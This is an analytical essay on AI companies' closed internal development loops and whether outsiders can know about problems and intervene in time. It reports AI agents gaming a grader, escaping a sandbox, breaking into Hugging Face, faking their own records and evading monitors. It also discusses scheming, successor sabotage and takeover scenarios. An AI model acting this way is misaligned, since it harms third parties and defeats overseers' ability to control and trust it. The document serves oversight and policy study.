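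The company also decides when to disclose incidents. The earliest of OpenAI's six incidents happened in October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it. Under the process it introduced with the disclosure, OpenAI aims to report simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. That would be much faster. However, complex cases involving third parties, in which somebody outside the company may have been harmed, will take longer. Any employee can flag an incident and appeal to senior leadership if overruled, but nobody outside the company has a say.

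ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had encouraged competitors to publish figures like its estimate that Claude led 26% of its research. Anthropic had not explicitly said how close it was to fully autonomous model improvement, which is more important to know.

Companies can have honest reasons to withhold information. A source in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to know to judge a model's risk. For example, a training method might be both a trade secret and the reason a model cheats. If the company redacts the method, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the secret or hiding the cheating.

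### The mathematical proofs

This year's mathematical results are the best evidence against premise 3, because they came from unreleased models and the public learned a lot from them.

On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Alpöge released a short statement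 and millions of lines of code for the proof checker Lean, but no formal paper. The proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated September 21, OpenAI revealed that it had begun training a new internal model on August 28. Within those 24 days, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. The pace surprised OpenAI's mathematicians.

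Even without access to these models, outsiders could see that capability had jumped, because they can check a proof without knowing how it was made. Most claims about AI can't be checked this way. If a company announces that its model is honest, or that it doubled the speed of research, outsiders have nothing comparable to verify.

Mathematicians also got OpenAI to reveal more than it had at first. After OpenAI announced many results without details, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel, surveyed the field about it and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), the panel also wanted the prompts, time and computing cost behind each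 result, and warned of a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else.

OpenAI continued, but a week later it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. It disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if each family answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. Companies that announce breakthroughs rarely reveal how often they failed. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

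OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of this release, gives no information on how the model behaved outside mathematics, what safeguards it ran under, or whether it was helping to build its successor. OpenAI did publish ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but these are weak evidence about its conduct, because Mills' sources said in November that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Constantin also reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent. AI research inside these companies instead involves large numbers of agents working together, and OpenAI's worst incident occurred in that setting.

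In late September, between the two announcements, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The public learned of the pause from press coverage of the incidents; the October announcement does not mention it. A reader who followed only the mathematics would have known about OpenAI's remarkable model without knowing that the company was struggling to control its most advanced systems.

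### Staff, leaks, filings and buildings

Employees are the most informative source that does not depend on public release. Mills' sources described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI that no benchmark could have revealed. But anonymous sources can be wrong or have an agenda, reporters can't easily check claims about a model that nobody outside the company can use, and satisfied employees have less reason to talk to a journalist.

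Employees also speak publicly. Over the summer, more than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, noted with surprise that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. No chief executives had signed, but OpenAI's account on X shared the letter. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, passed on a report that Altman had called it "very important" and said OpenAI was involved in its "language". The letter is good evidence of what senior researchers are willing to ask for in public, but OpenAI's apparent support makes it weaker evidence of what employees would say against their employer's wishes. Outsiders also learn nothing from it about any particular model.

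Leaks have revealed things that companies meant to keep private, such as the draft AI bill that Mowshowitz (2026) discussed in October in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Leaks are a poor source to depend on, because the weaknesses that let information out also let attackers in. AI Frontiers reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, and that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. As companies get better at protecting their models from theft, which almost everyone wants, outsiders will learn less from leaks.

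A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to tell investors about its business, and can face legal trouble if it misleads them. Mowshowitz learned a lot from Anthropic's filing, including how its message to investors differed from its other rhetoric and how control of the company works. The filing also contained Anthropic's concession about its acceleration threshold. But companies write filings around what matters to shareholders, and a private company doesn't have to file one until it wants to go public.

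Big purchases of computing power are hard to hide because data centers need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. Outsiders can estimate roughly how much computing power a company has, but they can't tell from the buildings what it is used for. The investor letter that AdamYedidia quotes estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Outsiders couldn't detect a rise to 90% by looking at the data centers.

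### How much a release can show

A skeptic could accept all of this and still doubt that release is worth much. The public gets a finished product and cannot see how the company made it. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. The public version may also have safeguards that the internal one lacks.

The first point is true, so release alone would never open a closed loop. The second is a bigger problem for formal tests than for ordinary use, because customers bring a model so many kinds of real work that it would be hard for the model to identify which of them are evaluators. But if it behaved well for every customer in case they were an evaluator, outsiders might still learn little about how it acts inside the company, where it has more powerful tools and perhaps different reasons to misbehave.

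This is why AdamYedidia, who otherwise likes Patel's proposal for public release before a model can help build its successor, doubts that a trouble-free release would be much evidence that the model is safe for that job. Patel also suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them to catch up. This adds to the doubt, because customers would then never see the model do the work that matters most here.

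A release that goes badly would be much more informative. If customers found that a model lied about its mistakes or got around its restrictions, outsiders would have a strong reason to object to that model building the next one, and the company could not redact their evidence.

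## Why late knowledge limits intervention

Evidence that a model is misbehaving is of little use unless somebody can act on it while the misbehavior can still be stopped. Outsiders need the early knowledge, time and leverage described in premise 4. They also need to be able to undo what the model has already done, which is easy to overlook.

In a closed loop, outsiders learn about AI progress later and have more trouble forecasting it. Stix and colleagues point out that for about a decade, outsiders could watch AI progress and extrapolate from it, which gave governments some chance to prepare. Governments lose that chance if progress speeds up inside a company and they see only the older products. Even a company that wanted to tell outsiders everything could report only what it can measure, and its models may develop capabilities that the available tests can't measure.

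The time to act shrinks because a company has a strong incentive to use a better model as soon as it has one. Each replacement leaves less time to examine the previous model.

Outsiders have less leverage over a company that doesn't sell its model, because selling a product exposes the company to pressure from customers, who can leave, and regulators, who can forbid the sale. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei wanted the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed". Blocking or reversing releases would not affect a model that the company never puts on sale.

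A closed loop is safer than public release in one respect. A company can switch off an internal model without cutting off any customers, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But switching the model off does not remove the code it wrote, the training data it produced or the grades it gave to its successor's answers. To undo its effects, the company would have to find all of that, work out which parts matter, and perhaps retrain the successor.

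### A timing example

A simple formula shows how the delays add up:

further generations = (delay before outsiders can see the model + time to assess it + time to decide and act) / length of a generation

This measure is the number of model generations, after the first, that the company gets through before outside action takes effect. Counting starts when the company begins using the first model.

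Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders wait three months to see a model, take one month to assess it, and need six months to decide and act, for a total of ten months. In that time, the company gets through 2.5 further generations if it builds a new one every four months, or 5 if it needs only two months for each.

| | Four-month generations | Two-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month wait for access, six months to decide | 2.5 | 5 |
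| Immediate access, six months to decide | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| Three-month wait for access, two months to decide | 1.5 | 3 |
| Immediate access, two months to decide | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Immediate access reduces the total delay to seven months, but slow decisions account for six of those. Cutting the decision to two months would help more than giving outsiders access on the first day. Faster development can also cancel the benefit of access. Outsiders with immediate access to a two-month loop are 3.5 generations behind, compared with 2.5 for outsiders who wait three months for access to a four-month loop. A waiting period in development makes each generation longer, so outsiders are fewer generations behind.

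Stix and colleagues give an example of how development might speed up this much. They assume that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and that AI assistance raises this to a ninth. The time t, in years, that the faster process takes to make one year of ordinary progress is then the solution of

9^t = 3, so t = 1/2.

A year of progress takes six months. The paper describes this as tripling the rate, but because the improvements compound, it is a doubling, about the same factor that METR estimates for Anthropic's overall pace.

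The formula leaves out several things. Outsiders can start deciding before they finish assessing, which would shorten the total time. But generations may also get shorter while outsiders deliberate. If successive generations took four, three, two and one months, ten months would cover four of them instead of 2.5.

A six-month decision would be very quick for a new law but slow for an agency that already had the power to issue an order. In the June essay that Axios reported, Amodei called the policy apparatus "slow and rickety". He also wrote that month that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly pursued measures that kept options open or prepared governments to react fast later, and that these were no longer enough. Preparation is still the most direct way to speed up the decision.

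How much a delay of 2.5 or 5 generations matters depends on how many generations remain before a mistake becomes permanent, which nobody knows. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI six generations after recursive self-improvement takes off, but thinks the true number may be far lower. If six were right, outsiders who learned of developments five generations late would have one generation left in which to intervene.

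### A flaw that passes to the successors

*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two ways this could go badly wrong. In the first, a company gives its best internal model a broad mission to improve AI research. The model does well, cutting the cost of training to a third, say, and the developers give it bigger jobs, more computing power and more autonomy. Then it runs into obstacles, such as lengthy ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Whenever it quietly gets around one of these, training reinforces the habit. After many rounds the model routinely gathers resources, avoids oversight and protects its goal from interference, and in the extreme case these habits replace the original mission.

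Stix and colleagues call this scheming: pursuing unintended goals covertly and strategically. A scheming model with access to the training process could change how the company trains its successors, sabotage the safety research that might expose it, or alter the monitoring systems. Patel worries about a group of agents that poisons the training data for future models and leaves holes in the test environments so those models can escape. By the time the developers notice, copies may be running throughout the company, and taking back control may be very hard.

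This scenario requires a model to acquire an aim that nobody intended, hide it from people who work with it every day, and have enough access to affect training. It also requires developers to be moving too fast to check each model properly. In April 2025, the scheming that Stix and colleagues could cite was "incompetent" and came from controlled experiments.

Outside access may add little when a model is deceptive, because a model that can fool its own developers, who have its logs and weights, can probably fool a customer or a visiting regulator. The case for outside access is stronger for flaws that nobody is hiding but that developers overlook or consider unimportant, and one such flaw is well documented.

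### Evidence that models inherit flaws

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. The company had trained the model with a reward for playful language, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a creature. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

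As mentions of goblins became more common under the Nerdy setting during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which the model writes answers containing this verbal tic, some of those answers become training examples, and the model trained on them produces the tic more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

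The dates are the most useful part of the account for premise 4. OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The company did not find this very alarming, and it connected the goblins to the Nerdy personality only after launching GPT-5.4. It retired that personality in March. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the root cause. OpenAI then added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins when GPT-5.5 worked in Codex, the company's coding tool.

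In the formula's terms, OpenAI had no wait for access and needed nobody's permission to act. It still took about four months, though not of continuous work, and the fix came too late for the next model's training. OpenAI might have moved faster on a dangerous flaw, but such a flaw might also be harder to spot than this one. Users noticed this problem at the start and again with GPT-5.4, which they could do because the models were on sale.

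The goblins show that a trait can spread by accident through training data. Experiments on "subliminal learning" test whether a trait can also spread through data that appears unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes came to prefer cats too. If this happened readily in ordinary training, a company could remove every suspicious sentence from its data and still pass on a flaw.

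*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. A number called the rank sets the add-on's size. The effect was strongest at middling ranks, weakened at high ones, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the background instructions. In one test, a student model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training it did so in 50.4%, but only with the instructions used in training. With no instructions, the figure was 12.9%.

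Big developers can afford to train all of a model's weights, which makes hidden transfer through unrelated data a less likely route. But it can't be ruled out, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's own service, and OpenAI does not say which method that service uses.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can transfer in a setup closer to a development loop. The student model wrote its own answers and a misaligned teacher model only scored them, piece by piece, but the student still picked up the misalignment. The teacher determined which subjects and tasks the student misbehaved in most, while the data affected how much misalignment it inherited. A company that uses its current model to grade the next one therefore can't assume that the new model is safe from the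 old one's flaws just because it was never trained on the old one's writing. The experiment does not show that the models companies use today have such flaws.

These findings also don't show a model deliberately corrupting its successor. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute built for a version of this. The model plays a research assistant inside an AI company and gets a task such as generating training data, summarizing experiments or choosing a monitor. The research may aim to change another model's values or make it less inclined to preserve itself. The assistant can sabotage the work by deliberately doing it badly, so that the other model changes less, or changes toward the assistant's own values. This would be hard to catch in real life because bad research is common and usually unintentional.

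There is good evidence that flaws can pass from one generation to the next, and that a developer may find the cause too late for the next model. It is still a forecast that a model would hide a dangerous aim and pass it on through several generations.

### Power that nobody outside can check

In the second scenario of Stix and colleagues, the AI does what its operators want, and the danger comes from the operators. A company automates its research and makes very rapid progress, mostly through better software. It needs little new hardware, so outsiders see none of the construction that usually accompanies a big advance. The company can then use its enormous workforce of AI systems to outcompete ordinary firms in almost any business. Regulators are too slow to keep up, and employees have less bargaining power because the company no longer needs many of them.

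From there, a government might drift into dependence on the company for intelligence, cyber defense and advice, and give it political power without anyone planning it. Or a few insiders might seize power on purpose. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a handful of trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the next model. They could give AI systems hidden loyalties, hack and take over automated weapons, develop military technology in secret, or paralyze a country's defenses before anyone organized resistance.

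The usual protection against secret plots to seize power is that they need many people, some of whom will refuse or talk. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario that opens in July 2027, the chief executive fears that the government will nationalize the company or regulate it out of existence, and considers building secret loyalties into its models. The executive lacks the technical skill to do this and doesn't dare to ask the engineers. But AI already does most of the company's software research, and the executive has an unmonitored model that never refuses a request, so the plot needs no human accomplice at that stage.

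The scenario also assumes a power-hungry chief executive, and AI Futures Project leaves readers to decide how dubious that is. History has plenty of such people, so this assumption is less doubtful than the claim that the company could get so far ahead without visible hardware. If Tadepalli is right about how much research depends on computing power for experiments, the company would have to buy more chips to keep speeding up, and people would notice.

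*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds an economic argument for why a short lead could last. It considers a group that is ahead of everyone else on the same growth curve, say by one year. If output doubles every year, the leader's output is always twice that of its rivals. If growth speeds up until output doubles four times a year, the same one-year lead makes the leader's output sixteen times as large. Outsiders who learn of the leader's progress late could then find it too strong to challenge, even if the same delay would have been tolerable under steady growth.

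Research on how democracies fail suggests paying attention to governments as well as companies. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), democracies now erode more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of classic coups, and digital surveillance helps those leaders suppress opposition. Rulers have long protected themselves by dividing armed force among rivals. Dividing control of computing in the same way helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Showing a secret model to the president's office alone would therefore be a poor safeguard, because it might just add a second party that the public can't check.

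*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts that it will lead to one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Secrecy partly explains why correction would fail, since courts, voters and rivals can't correct what they don't know about, but it doesn't explain why they would still fail after finding out.

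### Levers that need no release

Governments have considerable power over AI companies, whether or not those companies release anything. Courts can order them to stop, agencies can cancel their contracts, and trade officials can restrict exports of models and chips. Data centers also need land, permits and electricity. Even a company that has automated all its research keeps its computers in some country's territory. This is the best objection to premise 4. It is especially strong against the power-seizure scenario, which assumes that a national government could not stop a company even though it could disconnect the company's computers.

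Governments already regulate other dangerous products before they reach the market. Stix and colleagues describe how an American manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk. The company must then keep to the quantity it declared and the maximum number of people exposed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes applying AI rules to the company as a whole, perhaps once its annual spending on research or computing power passes a threshold. The rules could cover activities such as handling secret algorithms or watching for insider sabotage, whether or not the company launches a product.

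Most existing tools for intervention are blunt, however. Cutting power to a data center stops the closed loop, but it also stops customers' work and the company's safety research. Export rules do little about what a company does at home. Canceling a government contract hurts only a company that needs the business, and the government may need the company's model more than the company needs the contract. A government with only drastic tools will hesitate to use them on a suspicion.

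Courts and regulators need something to prompt them to act. A judge will want evidence of a violation or a likely harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that after OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI told European regulators as well as the public. The regulators could ask questions because the company had come forward.

More precise powers would help, but they take time to use fairly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophe, without giving it "overly broad or heavy-handed" power. In November, Amodei extended this proposal to internal training and deployment, with a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part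 2"*, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor. If Lifland is right, every hearing will involve an argument about what the evidence means, and the company may have a newer model before the hearing ends.

Some rules can take effect before anyone discovers a problem, because they require little knowledge of a company's AI systems. A rule that applies above a certain level of spending requires only a rough idea of the company's budget, and a cap on computing power for AI research, which Lifland favors, does not require the government to know what any particular model can do. Enforcing these rules later still requires knowledge, because somebody has to check that the company is obeying, and a data center doing forbidden research looks much like one serving customers.

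The objection therefore shows that governments have some power over a closed loop, which is consistent with premise 4. Leverage is the requirement for intervention that governments are best able to meet. They are much less able to know when to use it, or to use it within one or two generations of AI systems.

### If progress is gradual

Another objection is that all of this could happen gradually. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei calls recursive self-improvement "a broad spectrum of activities". AI companies have used models for years to filter data and make their chips' calculations more efficient, without anyone losing control. If automation keeps growing step by step, outsiders can watch the public models, extrapolate a few months ahead, and adjust the rules as they go.

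This is a good answer to the fear that AI will suddenly become much more capable in secret. By Brinton's figures, a regulator would have been right to assume this year that Anthropic's best model was somewhat better than its public one. Chip shortages may also keep progress gradual.

But gradual progress can still be fast. A company can improve its models smoothly and finish a generation every two months, and the formula gives a lag of five generations whether each step is large or small. Small steps make that lag less serious, but how long it remains tolerable depends on what the models can do by then. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The illustrative ten months falls within that range.

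Extrapolation also works better for capability than for behavior. A regulator can use this year's scores to guess roughly how well next year's model will write code, but not whether it will have inherited an unwanted behavior from its predecessor. When a flaw grows slowly, there is also no obvious time to act. The increase in mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models didn't cause a failed evaluation or a sudden change in any training metric. When the company first counted the mentions, they "did not look especially alarming", and they had months to spread.

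## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was slow to understand a problem far more serious than the harmless goblins. The problem was with a model that nobody outside the company could use, and its agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both published long reports on August 26, which makes this an unusually well-documented case for testing premises 3 to 5.

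OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into software and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed-off environment without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI told the investigators that it had never intended the research model for production. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model was comparable in scale to Sol, and the company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it.

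### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | The public knows nothing |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue | The public knows nothing |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | The public knows nothing |
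| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests | The public knows nothing |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts the agents out |
| July 16 | Staff do not know that OpenAI's agents are responsible | Hugging Face announces an attack by unidentified AI agents |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the connection | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
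| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public learns whose agents they were |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing. Different employees saw different parts of the problem. Those who answered the June 27 alert traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, the responders treated what they found as a security fault, closed the hole and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but the leaders in charge did not realize that agents had been communicating or why it mattered. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and soon had a new board. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

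Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before OpenAI knew it was responsible for the attack. Hugging Face could tell that a swarm of AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they used. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack only after the July 19 alert about agents that had been breaking further into OpenAI's own systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

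Hugging Face, an outsider, therefore reacted faster than the developer. It had its own logs and an obvious reason to look at them. It first tried to analyze the logs with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers.

### What the agents were after

About 1,200 agents found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took four private code repositories, along with credentials and limited internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

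The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had worked out the right answers by a shortcut, but expected the grader to check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the grader. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing and they could have submitted their answers days earlier.

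Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. The agents often tried to get around automated security checks and an imagined grader, but they rarely seemed to be hiding from people. This is weak evidence for the scheming that Stix and colleagues feared.

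The incident is better evidence that a model can learn bad habits in training and carry them into other work. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs for the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and were rewarded for it. Some of that training took place while agents were using the first message board, so the model kept what it had learned even after the board was wiped.

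On July 19, agents running on a second unreleased model, related to Astra, found material the first model had left behind in the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down only the original agents would not have prevented this.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them and set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first signs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models and their behavior. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, and any wider pattern of misbehavior. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

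The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI selected all of these transcripts. During a second visit, the investigators worked out that they covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later put the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search. With these, they had slightly over 90% of the activity on the main board.

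The investigators learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records. They found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests. If the work had ended after the planned two days, they would have warned readers that their data were incomplete, but they would not have known about the faking.

The investigators never got to use the unreleased model. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Although this was a sensible precaution, it meant the investigators could read what the model had done but not test what it would do in other situations.

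Three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was meant to examine. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

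OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the general terms of the work. It allowed no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in the future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

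Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI, which had the most at stake, chose the investigators and what they saw. The account of what the agents did between July 8 and 13 still looks fairly solid, since OpenAI kept supplying data when the investigators pointed out gaps. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. OpenAI provided the interviews and nearly complete transcripts, but not the research model or the training data.

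The bigger gap is that the investigators had no mandate to examine why staff three times saw warnings and let the tests continue or restart. That question is crucial for premise 5, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that account short on reflection about the company's decisions and safety culture.

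### If the agents had left Hugging Face alone

The public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face, its victim. OpenAI's security team found the agents through its own monitoring, and might have connected them to the attack without Hugging Face's announcement. But OpenAI had known for weeks before the attack that agents were reaching the internet, and had not told the public.

A quieter episode suggests that such incidents can go unrecognized for months. Fortune (2026) describes how AI agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits. According to software developer Simon Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed the edits on June 2 and cleaned them up as spam. Activity stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI intervened. Independent researchers worked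 out what had happened only in late August.

The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, which is good but not conclusive evidence. If they were, the failure went unrecognized for months even though it left thousands of traces on a public website. Outsiders would have nothing to find if a failure were confined to OpenAI's own servers. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quotes an employee's remark to *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

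However, OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it, and later described the break-in at its own research systems, which it could perhaps have kept quiet. It had less choice about disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face's records already pointed to an OpenAI server.

The case gives weaker support to the idea that public release would have revealed the problem. Sol was a commercial product, but the agents in the attack ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In OpenAI's later tests, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. Customers might therefore have used the research model for a long time without seeing anything similar. To find the problem, outsiders would have needed access to the tests as well as the model.

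### An evaluation, not a development loop

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, not writing training code for a successor or grading its answers, so the incident is not an example of a closed development loop going wrong. The research model may hardly count as internally deployed under Kwon and Casper's definition, which requires a system to be doing useful work.

The research model had some connection to the development of other models. After the incident, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and others derived from it. It also promised more safety testing for unreleased models that it uses as "teachers" for other models. Outsiders would want to know whether the research model would have shaped commercial products as a teacher, but Wijk and colleagues note that this question was out of scope.

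In its July 21 disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the model as "pre-release", which suggests that it would later go to customers. A July 28 update instead called it an internal research prototype never intended for release. A model's intended use can determine which rules apply to it, but outsiders had no way to check either description.

The case also counts against the strongest version of premise 5. OpenAI let critics see thousands of pages' worth of embarrassing records and published its own mistakes, and outsiders learned far more from that than they could have from ordinary use of a chatbot. But this happened after the attack, and nothing in the case shows that an evaluator on site in June would have understood the message board sooner than OpenAI's own staff.

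### What OpenAI promised and what governments did

OpenAI promised to isolate its test environments more strictly and to use safety training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible. It also now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol when the model uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error stage of training). Severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. New rules are meant to clarify who can stop a test and who can restart it.

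These measures address what went wrong in June and July. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But its researchers had improved the monitoring for this kind of behavior with hindsight from the investigation, and the next failure may look different. The new alerts go to OpenAI employees, and the plan gives outsiders no power to stop anything.

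OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On August 26, its largest planned run was still on hold. The pause was a real setback for the company, but OpenAI itself chose when to pause and what evidence would be enough to resume.

American lawmakers responded mostly with letters. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues demanded more information from OpenAI. The company replied on August 31, and the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the agents' logs. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, members of both parties on a House homeland security subcommittee asked for a briefing, including on why OpenAI had not identified the activity sooner. Blumenthal sent seven questions and called for mandatory independent audits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026)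 reported that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a disaster management subcommittee, had opened an investigation with 16 questions and a broad request for documents.

OpenAI had reported the incident to European regulators, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach.

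Blumenthal wanted answers by September 24 and Hawley by October 1, which were 75 and 82 days after the attack began. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At that point Congress was still collecting basic facts about the previous model, despite a public scandal, an admission by the company and interest from both parties.

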